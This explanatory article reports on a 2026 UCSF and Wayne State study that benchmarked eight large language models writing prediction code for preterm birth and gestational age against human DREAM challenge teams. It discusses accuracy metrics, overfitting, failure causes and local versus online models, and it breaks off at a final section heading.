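# Eight generative AI systems as builders of preterm birth and gestational age predictors: results of the 2026 UCSF and Wayne State study

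## What the models had to predict and how accuracy is measured

Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, had eight AI systems write programs that use molecular measurements to predict whether a woman will give birth too early or how many weeks pregnant she is. Four of the systems produced programs that worked. Human teams had tackled the same four tasks in earlier contests. The best AI-written model came close to the middle-ranked team on three tasks and beat the top-ranked team on the fourth, which was estimating the stage of pregnancy from placental tissue. The best AI-written models predicted preterm birth only a little better than guessing.

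The AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which companies train on text and which answer written requests, in this case with program code. The contests are DREAM challenges, in which teams build prediction models from shared data and the organisers score those models on data the teams cannot see. Two of the study's researchers led these contests. Marina Sirota of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) co-led one, and Adi Tarca of Wayne State University in Detroit led the other two, according to Gadye in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, a UCSF news account.

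### Preterm birth and gestational age

A full pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, and a birth before 37 weeks is preterm. For one of the contests, *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023) defined early preterm birth as birth before 32 weeks.

Sarwal and colleagues put preterm birth at approximately 11% of infants worldwide, but Bradley, Blencowe and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, estimate 9.9% of live births in 2020, or 13.4 million babies, with an uncertainty range that reaches 11.2% (*Born Too Soon*). An older estimate for 2010 was 11.1%, but the 2010 figure in the newer series is 9.8%, so the drop from 11.1% to 9.9% reflects revised statistics more than progress. About 85% of preterm births occur between 32 and 37 weeks, so early preterm births, those before 32 weeks, make up roughly 1.5% of all births.

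Complications of preterm birth are the leading cause of death in children under five and killed about 900,000 children in 2022. Survivors have higher rates of respiratory illness, cerebral palsy and blindness, and the risk is greatest for babies born before 32 weeks.

Prediction is hard partly because preterm birth covers several conditions. Tarca, Pataki and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age*, call it a syndrome. In about a third of cases, doctors deliver the baby early on purpose, for instance because the mother has preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) or because the fetus is growing too slowly. The rest begin spontaneously, either with labour or with the waters breaking before labour. A single set of blood markers is unlikely to track all of these conditions. The two strongest known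 predictors of spontaneous preterm birth are a short cervix on a mid-pregnancy ultrasound and a previous spontaneous preterm birth, but the second can't be used in a first pregnancy.

Better warning of preterm birth would be useful because doctors have treatments to offer. Tarca and colleagues report that vaginal progesterone lowers the rate of birth before 33 weeks by 45% in women with a short cervix. Doctors can also give corticosteroids to help the fetus mature, and magnesium sulfate before 32 weeks to prevent cerebral palsy.

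All of these treatments depend on knowing the gestational age, the number of weeks a pregnancy has progressed, counted from the last menstrual period. OmicsDI's record for the blood data, *Whole blood transcriptomics data in preterm birth and early preeclampsia*, defines it as the number of days between that date and the date of the sample, divided by seven, with the starting date corrected if it doesn't match an ultrasound. DREAM Challenges, the organisation that runs the contests, points out that the date relies on the patient's memory, and that ultrasound is costly and becomes less accurate after the first trimester. A wrong date can lead to unnecessary interventions and poorer care.

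Sarwal and colleagues go further, writing that ultrasound is often off by several weeks, though one of the works they cite concerns late pregnancy, when ultrasound dating is least accurate. They add that only 55.1% of women deliver within a week of their due date. Some of that spread must come from natural variation in how long pregnancies last, which no dating method could remove.

The "correct" gestational age in the blood data is the same clinical estimate that a molecular test is supposed to improve on, so a model can at best reproduce that estimate. Tarca and colleagues recognised this. After their contest closed, they also predicted the time left until delivery, which does not require an estimate of when the pregnancy began, and the accuracy was about the same.

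### Blood, placenta and bacteria

The blood task is to predict gestational age from gene activity in the mother's blood. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so the amount of each RNA in a sample measures how active its gene is. Many of these amounts change as pregnancy advances, so a model can try to estimate the week of pregnancy from them.

The placenta task has the same target but starts from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change in a regular way as tissue ages. Laboratories read these marks with a chip that checks fixed sites along the DNA. The type DREAM Challenges describes checks about 850,000 sites. A formula that turns the marks into an age is called an "epigenetic clock". The review *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age* reports that clocks built from umbilical cord blood or other tissues do not give accurate ages for placental samples, so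 the placenta needs its own clock. Researchers need a reliable one mainly to find placentas that look older than their actual gestational age and to learn whether this is associated with disease.

The preterm and early preterm tasks use vaginal bacteria. Laboratories sequence a gene that all bacteria carry and sort the results by type of bacteria, so each sample becomes a long list of proportions. Golob and colleagues write that in earlier studies, women who delivered preterm were more likely to have a diverse mix of bacteria not dominated by *Lactobacillus*. But the contest notice carried by ISCB, a professional society for computational biology, described it as controversial whether the bacteria differ at all between term and preterm pregnancies. So for preterm birth, unlike gestational age, nobody could be sure beforehand how useful the data would be for prediction.

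### Overfitting and the hidden test set

The training data for the placenta task contain about 360,000 methylation measurements for each of about 2,000 samples. The number of measurements per sample is about 180 times the number of samples, which raises the risk of overfitting. An overfitted model matches chance patterns in the training data and then predicts poorly on new samples.

A small example shows how easily this happens. Suppose ten women, some of whom delivered preterm, each have 360,000 measurements that are all coin flips unrelated to pregnancy. Each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance (two to the tenth power) of matching all ten outcomes, so about 350 of them will match by luck. An analyst who looked only at these ten women would see about 350 perfect predictors of preterm birth, but none would do better than chance for an eleventh woman. With 2,000 samples, no single coin flip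 would match every outcome. But models add up many weighted measurements, and when there are far more weights than samples, some combination almost always reproduces the training outcomes exactly.

Bacterial data make the problem worse. Two people typically share fewer than half of their microbes at the finest level of detail, so most entries in the table are zeros, and a rare bacterium that a few preterm mothers happen to carry can be mistaken for a warning sign. Researchers usually guard against this by discarding or merging most of the measurements, or by forcing the model's weights to stay small. Golob and colleagues noticed that all of their best-performing models aggressively pruned or merged the measurements.

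An overfitted model appears very accurate on the data it was fitted to, so modellers fit a model to a training set and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Tarca and colleagues split 735 blood samples from 149 pregnancies into a training set of 367 and a test set of 368, keeping all of each woman's samples in the same set. Otherwise, a model might do well on the test set simply by matching a woman to her own samples in the training set.

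Sarwal and colleagues warn of another common mistake, which is to pick the most promising measurements using everybody's data before making the split. In the coin-flip example, this would favour flips that happen to fit the test women too, so the test results would seem to confirm them. None of the four successful LLMs wrote code that leaked information in this way.

Separating the training data from the test data doesn't ensure a fair test if the same people hold both sets, because they can keep adjusting their method after seeing its test score. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe the "self-assessment trap", in which researchers who choose the data and the metric for judging their own method will give a biased verdict, even unintentionally.

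In a DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) challenge, the organisers judge the models rather than leaving this to the teams that built them. The organisers set a question, publish the training data, choose the metric and withhold the test answers. Teams submit solutions to a leaderboard, see how they rank, improve their models and make a final submission, which the organisers rank (DREAM Challenges, *The Science of a DREAM Challenge*, 2021). A challenge usually takes three to six months.

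The format does not remove luck. In the contest on blood samples each team could submit up to five sets of predictions for the test samples, and the organisers kept the best. There were 87 teams. Whoever comes first out of 87, with five tries each, is probably both good and somewhat fortunate, and Stolovitzky and colleagues acknowledge that statistical significance suffers as submissions pile up. The middle-ranked team's score is less exposed to this, which makes it the steadier yardstick for the LLMs. (The "best AI-written model" on each task is a pick of the same kind, since Sarwal and colleagues identified it by its test score, though from a much smaller field.)

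### Errors in weeks: RMSE

For the blood and placenta tasks the prediction is a number of weeks, and the measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To get it, take the gap between predicted and actual weeks for each sample, square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2}$$

Here are five invented pregnancies.

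| Pregnancy | Actual week | Predicted week | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 17 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 28 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 36 | 30 | −6 | 36 |

The squares sum to 45, their average is 9, and the RMSE is 3 weeks. The average error, ignoring sign, is only 2.2 weeks. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives more weight to the large error for pregnancy E. Halving that error to 3 weeks would lower the RMSE to 1.9, while predicting the other four perfectly would lower it only to 2.7. A model that is usually close but occasionally far off will therefore have a poor RMSE.

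A lower RMSE is better, but what counts as low depends on how much the true gestational ages vary. Guessing week 24 for all five pregnancies, without using the measurements, would give an RMSE of 8.5 weeks, so 3 weeks is a clear improvement. If all five women had been between weeks 22 and 26, the same guess would never miss by more than 2 weeks, and an RMSE of 3 weeks would be worse than ignoring the measurements. For the same reason, RMSEs from the blood task and the placenta task are not directly comparable.

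### Ranking cases: AUROC

For the two preterm birth tasks, the model gives each woman a risk score. The AUROC measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen preterm case scores higher than a randomly chosen term case.

Suppose three women who delivered preterm have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three who delivered at term have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a preterm case with a term case. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three term scores, and the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The preterm case therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

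The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a graph. Lowering the score at which a doctor would raise the alarm catches more of the preterm cases but also causes more false alarms among the term cases. The curve plots the share of preterm cases caught against the share of term cases that set off false alarms, and the area under it equals the number obtained by counting pairs.

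The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten would leave it at 0.78, although a woman with a 9% risk ought to get very different advice from one with a 90% risk. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is. If 100 of 1,000 women will deliver preterm, a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 might flag 60 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 who will go to term, so fewer than one in five of the women it flagged would deliver preterm.

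Small test sets add a lot of noise to the AUROC. Golob and colleagues had only 13 early preterm pregnancies among the 148 in their test data. Each of the 13 accounts for a thirteenth of the score, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by almost 0.08.

### Writing the code or making the prediction

One way to use an LLM for medical prediction is to ask it for the answer directly. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a clinical note from a patient's first day in hospital and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the patient was at high risk of dying during the stay. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues, 2026) asked LLMs for numerical risks of preeclampsia and compared their behaviour with that of a validated statistical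 model.

Sarwal and colleagues instead gave each LLM a written description of the data, their location and the outcome to predict, but none of the women's measurements. The LLM wrote roughly a page of code, which the researchers ran on their own computer to fit a statistical model to the training set and apply it to the test set. The study therefore tested whether an LLM can pick a sensible method and write a program that runs. The predictions come from ordinary statistics, in code that anyone can read and rerun. On both gestational-age tasks, programs written by LLMs from two different companies gave identical predictions.

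## The experiment: one prompt, two programming languages, four tasks

Sarwal and colleagues probably ran the experiment in roughly the first half of 2025, since one of the systems they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, came out that January and they released a preprint of the study in July. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* lists all eight systems.

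| System | Developer | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | OpenAI | Online |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Online |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Online |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Online |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | Alibaba | Local computer |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | Local computer |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Local computer |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepSeek | Local computer |

The "high" in o3-mini-high is a setting that makes the model reason longer before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen is a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The researchers ran the four local models on a Windows computer with 192 GB of memory, using LM Studio, a program for running LLMs locally. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so a failure in this experiment is weak evidence about current systems.

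Sarwal and colleagues point out that local models give researchers more control over private data. That control matters less than usual here because the online systems never received the women's measurements.

### From prompt to prediction

Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a high school student in Ann Arbor, Michigan, prompted the LLMs. More experienced colleagues had designed the test. The paper credits Sirota, Adi Tarca and three others with the methodology, and the two students and Claire Dubin of UCSF with the investigation. According to Gadye, the team worded the prompts carefully so that the LLMs would approach the data as the contest teams had.

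Each prompt described the data, their location, the outcome to predict, the number of measurements per sample, the division into training and test sets, and the metric. It also called for a plot of the results. The placenta prompt, for example, described the table of methylation measurements and called for a program that predicts gestational age and reports the RMSE on the test set. The LLM had to choose how to read and convert the data, what kind of model to fit and which packages (ready-made libraries of code) to use.

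The researchers prompted the LLMs after much of the work in a real project was already done. Sirota told Live Science that the data started "in good shape", and the tables had no missing values. Preparing the bacterial data had been a project of its own. Golob and colleagues combined nine studies that had sequenced different stretches of the same gene, and before they harmonised the results, samples clustered by laboratory technique. The contest teams also started from the harmonised tables, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but the experiment didn't test whether an LLM could have harmonised the data.

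The program had to do more of the preparation for the blood task. It had to download the measurements from the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive of gene activity data, find each sample's gestational age in the accompanying records, and match the two.

Each system wrote code in R, a language designed for statistics, and in Python, a general-purpose language popular for machine learning. The team's public repository, LLMDream, holds 48 of these programs, one for each combination of eight systems, three contests and two languages. For each system and language, a single program evidently covers both preterm birth tasks.

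An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different code each time. The researchers left the settings that control this randomness at their defaults and used the first program they got.

The researchers edited the programs only to disable lines that installed packages, since they had already installed every package the programs used, and to add lines that saved the individual predictions of programs that worked. They fixed no errors, so a program that referred to a nonexistent column failed, even though a person might have corrected the name in seconds. People who use LLMs for coding usually paste the error message back in and ask for a correction, so the experiment was stricter than everyday use.

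All the programs ran on one Linux server with 56 logical processors and 250 GiB of memory, so differences in hardware and software versions did not affect the comparison. The server was far more powerful than a typical laptop. The placenta training data alone contain about 720 million numbers, or nearly 6 GB at the usual eight bytes each, and statistical software often holds several copies in memory at once.

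### Points for working code

Two of the researchers, one of them experienced enough in R to have contributed packages, reviewed the output. For each task and language, a program could earn five points:

- 1 point for reading the data and putting them in the right format
- 2 points for fitting a model, applying it to the test set and calculating the metric
- 1 point for the plot
- 1 point for accuracy

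With four tasks and two languages, the maximum for a system was 40.

Four of the five points depended only on whether the code ran. The accuracy point went to programs that came within 0.1 weeks (RMSE) or 0.02 (AUROC) of the best AI-written model for the task, so it compared LLMs with each other, not with people. The best AI-written model on the preterm task had an AUROC of 0.57, so a program with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, would have earned full marks.

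The published points don't always follow the rule, either. On the blood task, the programs written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave identical predictions, but only DeepSeek R1 received the accuracy point. Correcting this would not change the ranking, but the total is still best read as a rough measure of how often a system's code worked. RMSE and AUROC are better guides to how well the models predict.

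### Statistical tests

The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate the margin of error for each RMSE. They redrew the test samples at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the RMSE. They did this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. For the AUROC, they used DeLong's method, which estimates the uncertainty directly from the rankings.

They then tested whether the best AI-written model and the top team's model differed by more than chance would explain. For the two gestational-age tasks, they used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the sizes of the two models' errors on each sample and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. For the two preterm birth tasks, they used a version of DeLong's test that accounts for both models having ranked the same women.

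The t-test has two weaknesses here. It compares average errors, whereas the contest score, the RMSE, gives extra weight to large errors. It also treats every sample as independent, but the blood data contain about five samples per pregnancy, and a model's errors are probably similar across samples from the same pregnancy. Ignoring this tends to make p-values too small. Golob and colleagues avoided the problem in their own contest by resampling whole pregnancies. The top team's lead on the blood task is probably still statistically significant, since its p-value was below 0.001.

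The AI win on the placenta task is less secure, with a p-value of 0.02. Sarwal and colleagues made four of these comparisons and counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for multiple comparisons, would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the placenta result would no longer be significant.

All four tests involve the top team. The claim that AI-written models matched the median team is based on their scores being close, without a test of the difference.

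### One attempt against five

Human teams had more chances. Sarwal and colleagues say that DREAM challenges typically allow three to five attempts and let a team keep its best. Teams in the blood contest submitted 331 entries, nearly four each. Teams in the bacterial contest could submit five models and see each one's score on the test data on a live leaderboard. Sarwal and colleagues confirm that people could use test-set feedback on the blood task and both preterm birth tasks. Neither people nor LLMs had this feedback on the placenta task.

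Extra attempts are worth most when the test set is small. Suppose someone enters random numbers as risk scores. The AUROC will vary around 0.5 from one set of random numbers to the next, with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

where *m* is the number of cases and *n* the number of non-cases. The early preterm task had 13 cases and 135 non-cases, which gives a standard deviation of 0.084. The best of five random entries will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, an AUROC of roughly 0.60. The median team scored 0.58 on this task. A real team's five entries resemble one another, so the gain from picking the best is smaller than this, but it's clearly not negligible.

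A single attempt could also misrepresent an LLM, so the researchers gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times. It again completed seven of the eight combinations of task and language. Accuracy varied because the programs used different models or tuned them differently, but its first attempt was fairly typical. The original result matched the average of the repeats in five of the seven cases, was better in one and worse in one.

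Sarwal and colleagues did not repeat the test for the four local models, each of which had written six programs, none of them working. If the attempts are independent and equally hard, a model whose code works 39% of the time would still fail all six about 5% of the time. So the results can't rule out that one of these models would succeed about one time in three. Sarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated runs might have produced working code.

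### Choosing the best AI-written model

Each of the eight LLMs had one attempt in each of the two languages, but the researchers picked the "top LLM" for each task by test score from up to 16 programs.

Only three programs worked on the blood task, and all three had the same RMSE to one decimal place, so choosing the best of them would have improved accuracy very little. Six programs worked on each of the other tasks.

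On the early preterm task, choosing the best of even six models can raise the top score by chance. The three highest-scoring models made identical predictions, so there were at most four different sets. By the same calculation as before, the best of four sets of random scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.59, and the best AI-written model scored 0.59. The model may still have learned something from the bacteria, but the best of four random sets would often score as high.

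The top team came from a much larger field than the best AI-written model, so luck probably favours the humans when the two are compared. The model's comparison with the median team is harder to judge, because that team benefits from its own repeated attempts but not from being picked out of the field.

No single system did best throughout, although the phrase "top LLM" can suggest that one did. o3-mini-high earned the most points, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 produced the best placenta model. The preprint's abstract said that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams". The published abstract says instead that "top LLM-generated models" matched the median team and beat a top team once, which is much closer to the scores.

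Anyone using an LLM for this kind of analysis has to pick a system before seeing test results, and half of these systems would have given them nothing that worked. A fairer procedure would have been to choose one program by its accuracy on held-back parts of the training set and score only that program on the test set.

### Could the LLMs have seen the contests?

By early 2025 the winning solutions to two of the three contests had been public for more than a year, so the LLMs could have been trained on them. Sarwal and colleagues do not examine whether this affected their results, but the publication dates give some indication.

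Tarca and colleagues described the winning blood model in June 2021. It condensed the activity of 6,106 genes into a smaller set of combined variables and then used ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero so that it can work with far more measurements than samples. Golob and colleagues published the bacterial contest in December 2023, along with the teams' code and most of the data, including the test outcomes. By January 2024 another paper, *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, had reused the data, preparing them as the winning team had described.

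The placenta contest is much more recent. The documentation for a software package, *Placental Epigenetic Clock to Estimate Aging by DNA Methylation*, dates the contest to 2024 and lists the package's model as the winner. A preprint about the package, *rplec*, appeared in February 2025. The test data entered GEO in July 2025, according to the record *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* (2025). The contest paper by Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues, *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* (2025), followed in August. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the preprint, the test data and the contest paper came out. GPT-4o is harder to date because OpenAI kept updating it.

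An LLM that had memorised the test answers could hardly have used them undetected, because it would have had to write hundreds of gestational ages into a one-page program, where anyone reading the code would see them.

Unlike the contest teams, the programs had access to the test answers, because they had to calculate their own scores. As a safeguard, people could read the code and check it for leaks.

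Training data that described a contest could also have helped an LLM in subtler ways, by indicating which kind of model did well, how to prepare the measurements, or which field of a GEO record contains the gestational age. The training data might also have included research published after the human teams had finished, which for the blood contest means several years of work.

The best AI-written models fell short of the top team on the blood and bacterial tasks but beat it on the placenta task, where the solution was newest. If having seen the contests had helped the LLMs much, they should have done best on the ones that had been public the longest. On the placenta task, the top team had combined several stages of random forests (models that average many decision trees), while GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both wrote versions of ridge regression, a standard choice for data of this shape that an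 LLM could suggest without having seen the contest. Three contests give suggestive evidence at best, but copying looks like a poor explanation for the placenta result.

Some human entrants to the placenta contest may have had help from chatbots that write code, which were in wide use by 2024.

### Contest organisers as judges

Sirota, Adi Tarca, Roberto Romero and Gustavo Stolovitzky co-wrote both the AI study and all three papers on the contests it used for comparison. Stolovitzky also co-wrote the warning about the "self-assessment trap".

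The risk of bias is lower here than usual because the contests had fixed the data, metrics and human scores in advance, and the researchers had not built any of the LLMs. The researchers' access to the contest records was also useful, because a paired test requires the top team's prediction for each sample, not just its final score.

Sarwal and colleagues could still influence the experiment through the prompts. People who had organised the contests knew what a sensible analysis looked like, and a well-informed prompt can steer an LLM towards one. Rewording a prompt after seeing how the resulting model scored would also have given the LLM an extra attempt, with feedback from the test set. The team reports a single trial for each LLM, but a count of trials with the final prompt wouldn't include any runs with earlier drafts. The rest of the experiment is easy to check because the repository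 contains the programs, the repeat runs of o3-mini-high and the output of every program, including the error messages from those that failed.

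## Which systems produced working models

Eight systems, four tasks and two languages make 64 combinations. In 21 of them, the program fitted a model, applied it to the test set and calculated its accuracy. All 21 came from the four systems that Sarwal and colleagues used online.

| System | R (of 4 tasks) | Python (of 4 tasks) | Total (of 8) | Score (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 4 | 3 | 7 | 33 |
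| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o3-mini-high failed only on the blood task in Python. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 completed every task in R but only the placenta task in Python. Gemini completed both preterm birth tasks in both languages and neither of the gestational-age tasks in either. Since one program covers both preterm birth tasks, all of Gemini's 19 points come from just two programs.

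The scores add little to the completion counts. Programs that failed got no points, not even the one for reading the data, although some seem to have read it, since their errors came while fitting the model. The one-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 is not meaningful, because DeepSeek R1 lost two points for missing plots and GPT-4o should have had one more for its accuracy on the blood task.

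### R and Python

The headline figures of 14 of 16 for R and 7 of 16 for Python exclude the four systems that never succeeded. Across all eight systems, R worked in 14 of 32 cases and Python in 7 of 32. Among the four successful systems, R's advantage varied a lot by task.

| Task | R (of 4 systems) | Python (of 4 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 3 | 0 |
| Placenta | 3 | 3 |
| Preterm | 4 | 2 |
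| Early preterm | 4 | 2 |

On the blood task, every Python program failed while downloading the data from GEO or extracting the sample descriptions. R has a large collection of packages for biological data called Bioconductor, and its tutorials include worked examples of loading GEO data. An LLM that had learned from those tutorials could largely repeat them. Bioconductor's usual package for this, GEOquery, also returns the measurements already matched to the sample descriptions, which removes a step where a program can fail.

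Three of the seven extra completions in R came from the blood task, and four came from the preterm birth tasks. The tables for the preterm birth tasks didn't come from GEO, so these GEO packages can't fully explain R's overall lead, although Sarwal and colleagues attributed it to them in their preprint. The Python programs that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 wrote for the bacterial data both failed, and each failure counts twice because each program covered two tasks.

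Counting programs instead of tasks gives a better idea of the amount of evidence. The four successful systems each wrote an R program and a Python program for each of the three contests, which makes 12 pairs. Both programs worked in five pairs, only the R program worked in another five, and neither worked in the remaining two. If the language made no difference, the five uneven pairs would all favour the same language about one time in 16. R's advantage is therefore probably real, at least for GEO data, but the evidence is only five pairs, and four of those came from two systems whose programs succeeded and failed in exactly the same cases.

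A task-dependent advantage for R also fits how people use the two languages. According to *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation* (2026), bioinformaticians choose a language mostly by which packages exist for it, so R dominates gene activity analysis and Python dominates machine learning. Python did as well as R on the placenta task, which was mostly machine learning once the program had read the table. Python also produced the most accurate placenta models, so a researcher who used only R for its reliability would have missed them.

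### How the programs failed

Sarwal and colleagues list the causes of failure but not how often each occurred. Most of them arose because the LLM had to write the whole program without seeing the data or running any of the code. A human programmer opens the file first, looks at the column names, and runs the code a few lines at a time.

Some programs tried to load packages that do not exist. The researchers had installed every real package that any of the programs called for, so the LLMs must have invented these names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports that invented names made up 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial LLMs from 2023 and 2024, and 21.7% of those mentioned by open-source ones. In five newer models, which Churilov tested in April 2026, the rate was between 3.6% and 5.0%, and about 4–6% of their Python answers contained at least one invented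 package. Errors at that rate would occasionally make a program fail, but they are far too rare to explain a success rate of 7 in 16.

The repair depends on what the program needed the package to do. If a real package does the same thing, a person can substitute it and adjust the lines that call it. Checking the name takes care because Python packages often have one name for installation and another for loading. Churilov's earlier count included 26 correct names of this kind by mistake. Checking also matters for security, because anyone can publish malware under a name that LLMs tend to invent. At least 23 of the names in Churilov's study had previously hosted malware. Disabling automatic installation, as Sarwal and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible precaution on any computer that holds patient data.

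Failures in reading the GEO records are harder to repair. The record for a blood sample gives the gestational age in one of its descriptive fields, under a label the LLM had to guess. A bioinformatician would open the record, find the label and correct the code within minutes, but a newcomer might not know where to look.

Other programs referred to variables that weren't in the data. This is usually the easiest error to fix, because the correct name is in the table's header.

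Some programs never joined the measurements to the sample descriptions, so they had nothing to predict at the modelling step. Joining two tables takes a line or two of code, but it's the repair most likely to go wrong unnoticed. If the tables list the samples in different orders and someone puts them side by side without matching them, the program will run without crashing but train the model on gestational ages from the wrong women. The model would then do badly on the test set, and the analyst might conclude that the blood contains no useful information. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bioinformatics tasks, warns that the share of analyses that run to the end can greatly overstate reliability.

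The remaining errors were wrong calls to functions that fit a model or draw a plot, such as passing an argument the function doesn't accept. An LLM can often correct these itself if it sees the error message. In *From articles to code*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a random forest program that crashed when splitting the data brought no information gain. The researchers pasted the error into the chat, and the next version worked. They counted that as a success, but Sarwal and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

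In five of the 21 successful cases, the program made its predictions but didn't produce the plot. According to the paper's text, three of these cases were in R, but the score table shows two in R (both from DeepSeek R1) and three in Python (two from o3-mini-high and one from Gemini). The systems' total scores add up only with the table's counts, so the error is probably in the text. A missing plot doesn't affect the predictions, and anyone who has them can draw the plot in a few lines of code.

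Someone who knows R or Python could therefore have fixed many of the failed programs, helped by the comments that the LLMs often put before each block of code. Nobody tried, so the number that could have been fixed is unknown.

### Repeat runs

o3-mini-high, the only system with more than one run, completed 87.5% of the combinations in its three repeats, as it had the first time. The comparison of accuracy covers the same seven combinations as the original run, which suggests that the blood task in Python failed all four times. A program with an even chance of working would fail four times in a row only once in 16. The other three successful systems failed there too, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and asking again in the same words would probably not have helped. The other seven combinations apparently worked every time. For this system, whether the code ran depended on the task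 and the language much more than on chance, while the accuracy of the resulting model depended partly on chance.

It would be risky to assume the same of the other systems. o3-mini-high was the strongest of the eight, and a weaker system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *BioAgent Bench* found more variation between runs among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4o's five completions and Gemini's four could each have been somewhat higher or lower in another run.

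More runs might also have produced working code from the local models, though some evidence suggests they would have helped little. *PROBE* (2026), a test of LLMs on programming problems in several languages, found that allowing more attempts typically raised the share of problems solved by no more than 10 to 12 percentage points, because a model's attempts tend to be similar.

Together, the four local models wrote 24 programs, and none worked. If each program had a 12% chance of working, all 24 would fail only about 5% of the time. Bad luck may explain any one model's failures, but as a group the local models were clearly much worse at this task than the online systems, which wrote 15 working programs out of 24.

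### Local and online systems

Each of the four online systems succeeded at least once, while the four local ones never did. If where a model ran had no effect on its success, the chance that all four failures would be local is 1 in 70. Sarwal and colleagues read this as favouring "larger cloud-hosted architectures". But the local models differed from the online ones in several ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

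The same LLM with the same settings should write equally good code on a company's servers and on a computer at UCSF, but the servers can hold a much larger model. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to four bits each, which is common for local use, they would take up about 335 GB, and the researchers' computer had 192 GB of memory. The versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

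The two DeepSeek models are the closest thing in the study to a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek trained the smaller one on the larger one's output. The larger model, DeepSeek R1, completed five of the eight combinations, and the smaller completed none. R1 is also open-weight, so open weights alone don't explain the four failures.

Size is the most likely explanation. *PROBE* found that the larger commercial models did better in every programming language it tested. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families, which removes some of the other differences. The smaller Qwen model invented 47.9% of the packages it recommended and the larger one 27.6%, with gaps of about the same size for DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma. (These rates are so high partly because the prompts asked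 for package recommendations, including for less common languages such as Rust.)

Settings could also have contributed. LM Studio's defaults differ from those of OpenAI's and Google's websites, and people who run models locally often use compressed copies that lose some quality. To test the effect of hosting fairly, researchers would need to run the same model locally and online, and for size they would need to run several sizes of one model on the same machine.

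Newer comparisons still find a gap, though a much smaller one than 15 working programs to none. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave 19 LLMs the same software for analyzing brain scans. All 11 closed models, which are available only through their developers, beat all eight open-weight models, which the researchers ran locally. When the instructions spelled out the tools and steps, the local models scored between 0.50 and 0.85 out of 1, and the closed ones at least 0.93. When the LLM had to work out the steps itself, as in the preterm birth study, the local models scored between 0.13 and 0.66, and the closed ones above 0.80. Without those instructions, the best local model was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, ahead of a larger Qwen model with 122 billion.

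The gap matters most to researchers who can't send their data to an outside company. The prompts in this study avoided that problem because they contained no measurements, but keeping data out of prompts is harder when the LLM also has to fix its own errors, since error messages can include values from the data. An agent, an AI system that runs code and acts on the results, normally needs access to the data itself. A hospital that wants this kind of help without sharing patient records outside the hospital needs a local model that works.

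### The "four of eight" claim

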